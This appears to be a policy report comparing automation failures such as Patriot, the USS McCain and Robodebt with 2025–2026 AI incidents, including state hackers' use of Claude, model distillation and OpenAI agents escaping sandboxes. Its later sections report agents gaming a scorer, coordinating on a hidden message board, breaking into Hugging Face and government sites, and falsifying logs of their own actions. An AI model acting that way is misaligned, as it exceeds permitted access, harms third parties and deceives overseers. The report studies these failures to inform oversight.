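High reliability theorists study organisations such as nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, whose members defer to whoever knows most, examine small failures closely, and let experienced operators depart from procedure when it no longer fits the situation. Patriot units did not work this way in 2003 and, in Hawley's view, still did not in 2017. The Army moves soldiers to other jobs before they become truly proficient.

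Ding blames the military's usual "waterfall" method of buying software, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and users have real influence only in the final tests, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Crews end up with confusing displays, and designers do not learn how people will use the product. In 1991 a Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but did not give it priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer that long without restarting it.

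The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory best, because a false radar track, an improvised standby rule and a misunderstanding about the firing mode combined to cause it. The Tornado case fits it less well, because the Army already knew that IFF was unreliable and that the computer misclassified aircraft. Better training might have helped, but even an expert would have had little time or information with which to overrule the machine.

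The McCain case fits poorly with high reliability theory. The ship's commander removed a safeguard when he departed from the normal way of operating, and the theory often counts such departures in an organisation's favour. A defender of the theory could reply that he acted from a lack of understanding of the system rather than from expertise.

As a contrast, Ding describes Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that develops its products in short cycles with the people who use them. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, its planning tool began to fail because there were so many flights, and the team made several fixes within 12 hours. The example is encouraging, but it covers a single 17-day operation in which a software error was much less likely to kill anyone.

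Ding makes a good case that choices by buyers and contractors contributed to the accidents, in the McCain's case as far back as a 2008 contract with Northrop Grumman, but how much they contributed is less clear. The American military typically uses the waterfall method, so many systems that never killed anyone must have been developed the same way. Showing that the method raises the accident rate would require comparing many systems developed with and without it, and he examines four cases.

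### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office had only a figure for the whole year. The scheme compared the two by "income averaging", which spreads the annual figure evenly over the year. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains that if the result suggested an overpayment, the scheme sent a debt notice without human oversight.

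A simplified example with invented rules shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200. For a fortnightly income *y* above $200, the entitlement is

B(y) = 600 − 0.5 × (y − 200),

with a minimum of zero. A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then stops work to study and claims the benefit for the other 13, correctly receiving $600 each time. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages out at $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would be entitled to only $200, so the calculation finds an overpayment of $400 in each of 13 fortnights and produces a debt of $5,200. She owes nothing.

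Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Under the same rules, a man who claims all year and conceals $2,600 earned in a single fortnight was entitled to nothing for that fortnight and owes $600. But his income averages $100 a fortnight, below the $200 threshold, so the calculation shows no debt.

Better arithmetic could not have solved this, because many different patterns of fortnightly income can add up to the same annual total. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which many benefit recipients do not have. The royal commission's expert, writing in The Conversation, singled out students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

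Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

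Many people told the government that the scheme was wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews officials' decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases, and that oversight agencies held several inquiries. But a tribunal ruling settles only one person's case, so the department could keep sending notices to everyone else. The commission also heard evidence that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, reports that public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

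In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts from income averaging alone. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and in 2020 the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the victims. The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Holmes had expected to learn how "such a patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she says it was startling how many other ways the scheme had failed the public interest. She recommended that the authorities investigate some individuals, whom she did not name publicly, for possible criminal offences.

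The clearest change since then is that the government no longer raises debts based on averaging alone. The settlement and the referrals deal with past conduct and leave open whether a department would now stop a profitable scheme the first time a tribunal ruled against it.

### Governments investigating themselves

| System | Harm | When people inside government knew of the problem | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
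| Patriot | 22 March and 2 April 2003 | Hawley's warning in 1992, then tests and exercises before the war | Air Force control of firing, after 2 April 2003 |
| USS John S. McCain | 21 August 2017 | Before the collision, when crews were switching off touch screens | Mechanical controls, planned from summer 2020 |
| Robodebt | From July 2015 | By the end of 2016 at the latest | End of debts based on averaging alone, November 2019 |

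Robodebt ran for about 52 months. Even if nobody in government understood the problem until the end of 2016, the scheme continued for some 35 months after that. In the military cases, people inside the services knew of the faults before anyone died. A law requiring prompt incident reports would therefore have done little good in any of the three cases. None of them had someone with both the knowledge and the authority to stop the system.

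Official inquiries also tend to focus on the people operating an automated system rather than those who built it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page official report, and none to RCA, the company that built the ship's combat system. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what their training taught them.

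Outsiders usually looked further into the causes than the government that operated the system. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the loss of the Tornado on the British aircraft's faulty transponder and found no negligence. Britain had lost two airmen and had its own reasons to investigate. Its inquiry accepted that the transponder had probably failed, but also listed Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training among the contributing factors.

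Even so, outsiders depend on what the government gives them. The Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* attributes the late release of the British findings partly to trouble obtaining usable American technical data. The American report on the F/A-18 took more than 20 months to appear because the general in charge wanted its findings reviewed, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. The NTSB had to redact parts of its McCain report that the Navy designated as controlled information, and it could only recommend changes.

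Australia's royal commission had stronger powers, and the government produced more than 958,000 documents for it. But it was set up only because the opposition had promised an inquiry and then won an election. A new government has much more incentive to expose its predecessor's failures than to look for its own.

### Where the comparison with learned systems fails

Investigators of rule-based systems can usually find the faulty rule. Anyone can redo Robodebt's calculation by hand and show that the student owes nothing, and the Tornado inquiry could identify the criteria that were too broad. A learned system has no such rule to find, because its behaviour comes from parameters that training adjusted over a huge number of examples. An investigator may therefore reproduce a bad result without discovering why it happened or which other inputs would cause it. Repair is also less certain, since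 retraining a model to correct one fault can change its behaviour in other cases.

The older systems also had a narrow range of action. Patriot could shoot at what its radar showed, and Robodebt could generate debts. An AI agent chooses its own steps, and its designers cannot list them all in advance. Robodebt is also closer to abuse of power than to loss of control, because the software worked as its owners intended and they chose not to stop it.

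Ding's diagnosis also needs adjusting, because frontier developers do not follow the waterfall method. They release a model, watch how people use it and revise it. Ding suggests that commercial firms' experience of working this way could make military software safer, but warns that adapting their finished products to military users' feedback may cost too much. A department that buys a frontier model could then, like the Patriot crews, have little say in its design.

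The danger of repeating one mistake many times does carry over to frontier models. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* argues that people make different errors, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment. Identical copies of software can. Robodebt, for example, applied one bad formula to hundreds of thousands of people. If many agencies ran the same frontier model, they would share its faults.

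Excessive trust is also a problem with systems a state builds itself, and putting a person in charge is a weak remedy. American air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that Hawley says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting it. He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of who officially makes the decision.

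## The 2025 espionage campaign that ran on an American model

The Patriot, McCain and Robodebt failures happened without an adversary. In September 2025, however, the American company Anthropic caught hackers using its Claude model to break into the computer networks of organisations in several countries. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

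According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, in which the group took login details and other internal data. It also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term use.

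Human operators picked the targets and approved the main decisions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several actions a second. With that share of the work automated, the same staff could run at most five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

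The hackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms, and Anthropic noticed them only because they kept going long enough to stand out. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November. The authorities learned of the campaign within weeks, but they depended on a company to look for it and tell them. Anthropic's account mentions no government order or rule that helped to stop the campaign.

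Anthropic has reported other cases like GTG-1002. Its September 2026 misuse report covers more than 30 groups with similar labels, though some may not be working for states.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called it "made up" and others thought it exaggerated. The researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by CyberScoop, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations recognise the same attacker. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that defenders cannot tell whether they were also victims without these indicators. The American government's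 cybersecurity agency had recently published such indicators for other Chinese espionage.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered criticism of the autonomy figure as well. A percentage of "tactical work" depends on what one counts. In one stage, by Anthropic's account, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, or between 1 and 14 percent of the total time. But the operator decided to go ahead with the break-in during those minutes, so the share of time understates the human role.

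Anthropic could see directly that someone was using Claude to attack networks, so that part of its account is fairly reliable. It attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence", but outsiders cannot check that judgement, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their techniques, says only that the group has a "likely China nexus". Anthropic also had a commercial reason to present the case as it did, since it argued that the abilities the hackers exploited make Claude crucial for defence.

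### A foreign attacker and a domestic system

This case counts on both sides of the comparison between foreign and domestic threats. China chose the targets and directed the campaign, but an American company's model did most of the work, and the company's safeguards initially failed to stop the hackers.

The hackers also took a risk by using Claude, because Anthropic could see what they were doing and cut them off. No developer could have done either if the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers. They may have thought the better model was worth the risk. On cyber tasks, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the best closed models by six to ten months. The hackers could equally have chosen Claude for convenience.

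A foreign government that wants to avoid American supervision can instead steal a model, distil one or use an open-weight one.

### Theft of the weights

There is little evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters). In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee, Feith imagines a Taiwan crisis in which China attacks American military networks with a stolen frontier model, but he cites no actual theft of one. His closest example is Leon Ding, a former Google engineer who took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about AI while secretly building a business in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The case shows that an insider can get valuable material out of a leading company, but Ding took documents rather than weights. The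 lack of known weight thefts is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the victim may never notice.

Feith wants the government to give laboratories classified intelligence about threats, help them vet staff and coordinate the response to incidents. In return, laboratories would meet serious standards for monitoring, insider access and the security of their suppliers.

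The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that companies might not do enough by themselves, because a developer that spends what it takes to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind a rival that doesn't. It proposed that the government speed up permits and financing for large data centres if the companies adopt stricter security. It also called for a pilot data centre built to resist attacks by states. The federal help would make stricter security commercially worthwhile, but a company that could build without it could ignore the conditions.

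### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation is much better documented than theft of weights, although most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, attributing more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

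Anthropic based the attributions on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says that data from some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it has not published the underlying records. It also had a policy to defend, since it supports export controls on chips and Chinese progress had led some people to doubt that the controls worked. Anthropic argued that much of this progress came from American models. That may be true, but the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved the Chinese models.

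Distillation is not always theft. Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, and Fortune (2026) asked where improper copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic objects to the use of false accounts to evade its terms and its ban on sales to China.

The American government has since backed the general accusation. According to Feith, the White House said in April 2026 that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns through tens of thousands of accounts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to improve its Kimi K3.

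Copying may transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is relatively weak at hacking because Anthropic's filters block the most dangerous cyber requests, leaving few such answers to train on. If so, safeguards against misuse also protect against theft. But one comparison cannot establish this, since Moonshot may have put less effort into cyber skills.

Proposed defences include stricter identity checks, limits on how fast customers can query a model, and information sharing between companies about suspicious accounts. Anthropic is trying to make its models' answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, because a single reseller network controlled more than 20,000 of them and replaced those it lost. The US government has also applied an export control to a domestic model, Claude Fable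 5.

### Open-weight release

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. This is one reason AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the risk of misuse as irreversible.

In early 2025 the United States was still the main source of open-weight models. IFP counted about 30 million downloads of Meta's open models in a month, twice as many as DeepSeek's. By mid-2026 the most capable open-weight models were Chinese, and Beijing has let its developers publish them despite controlling those developers closely. An American ban on open-weight release would not have kept these models from anyone. It could still matter if an American company planned to publish a model much more capable than the Chinese ones.

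Countries and criminal groups without their own AI industry gain most from open release, but defenders gain too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The article adds that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not cover open-weight ones.

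### How far foreign models trail

Testers measure the lag by finding the older American model whose scores a new foreign model matches and counting the months between their releases. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On AISI's short cyber tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In simulated attacks on a whole network, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months.

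Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects estimates of both general and cyber capability in *Open-weight models*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is about six months older.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, general capability | About 3 |
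| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, general capability | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general capability | About 6 |
| AISI, releases of January to September 2025 | Open-weight models, cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

The estimates use different tests, so the last two rows do not show that the gap widened between July and October.

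The measured gap between models depends heavily on the test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 93. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80. Strong models can score similarly on easy tests even when their abilities differ, and developers may have trained on public questions. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on the private test.

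AISI says it did not tune the open-weight models for its tests, so the results may slightly understate their abilities. But the results may also overstate them, because the simulated networks have no active defenders and do not penalise an attacker for setting off alarms. AISI warns that its figures do not predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in cyber capability in April 2026.

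Kimi K3 had not matched the leading American models by July. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated corporate attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a separate test, it never gained full control of the software it was attacking, while those models did so in about 20 of 41 tasks. Yet Kimi K3 completed the entire simulated attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, provided that the failures alerted nobody.

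A model that trails by a few months can be much less capable. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every *D* months, a model that trails by *L* months can complete tasks 2^(−L/D) times as long as the leader's. With a doubling time of four months, a four-month lag halves the task length, and a seven-month lag reduces it to about 30 percent of the leader's. But if the lag holds, the follower will reach the leader's present level in four to seven months. A regulator that takes two years to restrict a capability would finish long after foreign models had acquired it.

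This is stronger evidence than Danzig's nuclear examples for his claim that proliferation closely follows innovation. It also means that keeping adversaries away from one American model gives defenders a few months to fix their systems. That can be valuable, but it does not permanently keep the capability from foreign actors.

### Could a foreign state be hiding something better?

The public evidence suggests that the most capable AI systems are usually American. They are therefore domestic to the United States, but belong to an ally of Britain and Australia, whose own laws reach the developers less easily.

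All these comparisons involve models that outsiders can test, and a foreign laboratory might have a better one that it has not released. But American companies hold models back too. Suppose a foreign developer's public models trail by *L* months, it holds new models back for *f* months, and American developers hold theirs back for *d* months. Its hidden model is ahead only if

f > L + d.

One of the unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic in October 2026 had finished training in July, so *d* can be at least three months. With a lag of four to seven months, a Chinese developer would have to hold back a model for more than seven to ten months to be ahead. That delay would be commercially costly for companies that compete by releasing models quickly, but not for a military laboratory.

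It would still need many chips. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei may produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. That figure understates the capacity available to China, because Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to some of Nvidia's restricted chips.

China's stated priorities are also evidence against such a secret project. Chan (2026), a China specialist who testified to a House committee in April, said that Chinese policymakers wanted to spread AI through the economy rather than build artificial general intelligence. But public plans are a poor guide to what an intelligence service does in private. A foreign agency could also train a model specifically for espionage that is weaker overall but outperforms American models at that task. A hidden foreign lead in overall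 capability therefore looks unlikely, but public tests cannot rule out a narrow one.

### The official assessments of 2026

The American intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026, and Director of National Intelligence Gabbard presented it to the Senate. In her statement (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026), she called China the most capable competitor in AI and said that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups. According to The Cipher Brief, the assessment concluded that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the assessment left out disinformation.

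A witness at a congressional hearing, quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, put China's most advanced AI about seven months behind America's. That is close to the technical estimates and compatible with the official view that China is the strongest competitor but still behind.

Gabbard did not mention GTG-1002. Her example of AI in cyberattacks was an August 2025 extortion campaign against government, health care and religious organisations. She did not name the AI tool, but the case appears to be one Anthropic reported that summer, in which a criminal used Claude. If so, her example also involved an American model.

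She told the senators that humans must stay in control of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". That warning could apply to American as well as foreign systems, but nearly everything else she said about AI concerned rival states, hackers or the battlefield.

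## The 2026 incidents in which developers' agents entered outside systems

Less than four months after Gabbard's testimony, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them and did not intend the intrusion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed other cases in which their agents entered outside systems without permission.

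### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it turned off safeguards that its commercial products have. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from an internal research model that it never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use in a more restricted form.

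Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which had mistakenly been given an impossible task. Some of these looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in software they all used. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

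Most of the agents therefore took no part in the attack. METR's president later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and even on that lower figure only 7 percent joined. But among the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent joined. This suggests that testing one agent at a time could miss the danger. It does not show what a typical agent would do after reading such messages, because the board attracted agents already looking for ways to cheat.

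The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's own investigators had inferred that the aim was to steal solutions.

Accounts also differed on whether the agents recognised what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' recorded reasoning and found that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and had joined in anyway. Fortune, by contrast, said that the AI did not know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may well be right that the agent did not intend to cause damage.

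At least 20 percent of the agents the researchers studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In every case they saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than people. But investigators rely on the same records, so a more successful attempt could have misled them too.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They altered another repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to cybersecurity tests. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi,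 2026) reports that the agents also used four other outside services. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research computing.

Fortune notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The researchers took no payment and said they had noted anything important that OpenAI removed. But they could not examine the earlier incidents in training, which may matter most for explaining the behaviour. OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents already had an unintended message board and unintended internet access. Training could therefore have rewarded the model for using them.

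METR has since called for independent investigations to look for such causes. The Decoder reports that investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

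OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July because of the separate activity inside its own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 8 May an agent in a training run tried to get around its lack of internet access. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team saw some of these cases at around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

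On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the software they were using to communicate. OpenAI took the software offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. As with the Patriot battery, some people inside the organisation knew of the problem, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood that agents were coordinating through a message board.

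The public learned of OpenAI's role 56 days after its agents gained internet access in May and 13 days after they escaped in July. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would have helped only if it covered the May event. With a 72-hour deadline starting on 26 May, the government would have known by 29 May, almost six weeks before the July escape. A 72-hour deadline starting when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident would have changed nothing, because OpenAI went public within a day.

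OpenAI shut down the test on 20 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, and it paused other training in August and September. Stopping one model could not solve the whole problem because a different internal model had taken part in the 19 July activity.

Another agent escaped on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. According to a complaint that California later filed, the agent left its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, detection was much faster than in July, but stopping a run still depended on someone reviewing the alert.

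### Australian and American government sites

After July, OpenAI began searching its records for other incidents. The records totalled 50 petabytes, newmoney's *AI agents* reports, so the company used AI to read them, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

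One of the Australian systems was a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents entered it in June, and the company told the government in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then announced the breach. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also entered a New South Wales government website in June and obtained non-public historical bushfire data. By then, OpenAI had sent notices about six Australian government sites.

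The intruder in Australia's case fits poorly into a division between adversaries and domestic developers, because it was a private company from an allied country, the United States. Australian security planners had no reason to treat the company as hostile and did not routinely oversee its tests. For roughly three months, the Australian government's knowledge of the Medicare breach depended on whether the company searched its own files.

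OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Commerce without permission. Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* adds that OpenAI was still investigating attempts to get into a Department of Education platform. In another incident, agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside hosting sites. OpenAI could not warn the users because, as a privacy measure, it had removed the information that linked the images to their accounts.

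The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits, which readers never saw, and had tried unsuccessfully to break into a public note-taking tool. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that the agents also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May, though Wikimedia has not established that they did. Other automated traffic could also have caused the outage, since bots already accounted for 65 percent of Wikimedia's most resource-intensive traffic in 2025.

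### Cases at other companies

In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Misconfigured tests led to these breaches. *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a TechRadar article by a manager at a security company, distinguishes incidents in which models broke through their isolation from those in which someone had left internet access open and told the models they were in a simulation.

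A model in the second situation may attack a real company while apparently doing exactly what it was told. That is mainly a failure by the people who set up the test, and better network controls should prevent most such attacks. The July attack is stronger evidence of loss of control, because the agents overcame barriers and pursued an aim that conflicted with their task. OpenAI's mistakes still contributed, including setting impossible tasks and deciding to let the June run continue.

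Meta has also said that its AI hacked into systems it should not have entered. On 5 August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during security evaluations. UK AISI ran those evaluations, so a government tester had the same difficulty as the developers.

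By the autumn, an incident of this kind no longer required a large laboratory. In late October, an AI hacking tool called Artex entered the systems of WorkOS, an American technology company, and copied customers' contact details and sales and support messages. A security researcher came forward and said that the tool had escaped from his test environment by accident and that he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that his tool was responsible, according to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), but WorkOS has not explained how the tool got out. WorkOS had itself left an old internal application open to the internet.

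| Case | Event | Discovery | Notification | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | Attack public on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Code run on 41 servers; four private repositories copied; five customer datasets accessed |
| Medicare statistics portal | June | OpenAI, after the event | Australian government in September | Unauthorised access |
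| New South Wales website | June | OpenAI, in its search of old records | By October | Access to non-public bushfire data |
| Anthropic's three cases | By July | Anthropic, by late July | Late July | Unauthorised access to three organisations |
| Wikimedia | May, if agents caused the outage | Wikimedia, by October | October | Hidden test edits; millions of requests; possibly an outage |
| WorkOS | From 25 October | WorkOS on 30 October | By November | Customers' contact details and business messages copied |

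### Damage compared with state-sponsored attacks

The agent incidents have so far done much less damage than the worst state-sponsored attacks. The NotPetya malware, which the American government blames on Russian military intelligence, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017, by a White House estimate. Hackers stole the records of about 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management in a breach that came to light in 2015 and that American officials have blamed on China.

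The largest known cost of the incidents may be OpenAI's search of its own records. If the search took a hundred days at $500,000 a day, it would cost $50 million, or 0.5% of the damage from NotPetya.

The difference from the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which had only a handful of confirmed intrusions, is smaller. Anthropic's own models later breached three organisations by accident. But the intruders' use of their access may matter more than the number of break-ins. GTG-1002 was collecting intelligence, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and the bushfire data is of little use to anyone once the test is over.

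The low damage is only limited reassurance, because the agents at Hugging Face had enough access to do more harm but, given their objective, little reason to. People with worse objectives already use AI. An industrial security specialist told the Senate about an attacker whose AI system directed him towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

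Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects accidents to become far more destructive. In a September essay arguing for slower development, he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least twenty times the damage from NotPetya. The July incidents caused nowhere near that much damage. But the agents did find previously unknown software flaws and coordinate a long attack without human direction, so his forecast builds on what has already happened.

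Incident counts are less informative than they appear because they depend on who searches for incidents and who discloses them. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. If both figures use the same definition, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents. Neither figure can be compared with the 100 organisations that OpenAI notified, because one incident may affect several organisations, and OpenAI prefers to send a notice even when it cannot tell whether the information its agents reached was public.

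OpenAI may therefore look worse than its competitors partly because it is searching harder. A company that has not gone through its old records will report fewer incidents, even if its agents behaved the same way. The comparison with foreign states has a similar problem, because state hackers try to hide their intrusions and no foreign intelligence service notifies its victims afterwards. The totals for developers and for foreign states are both probably too low, and nobody knows which is further off.

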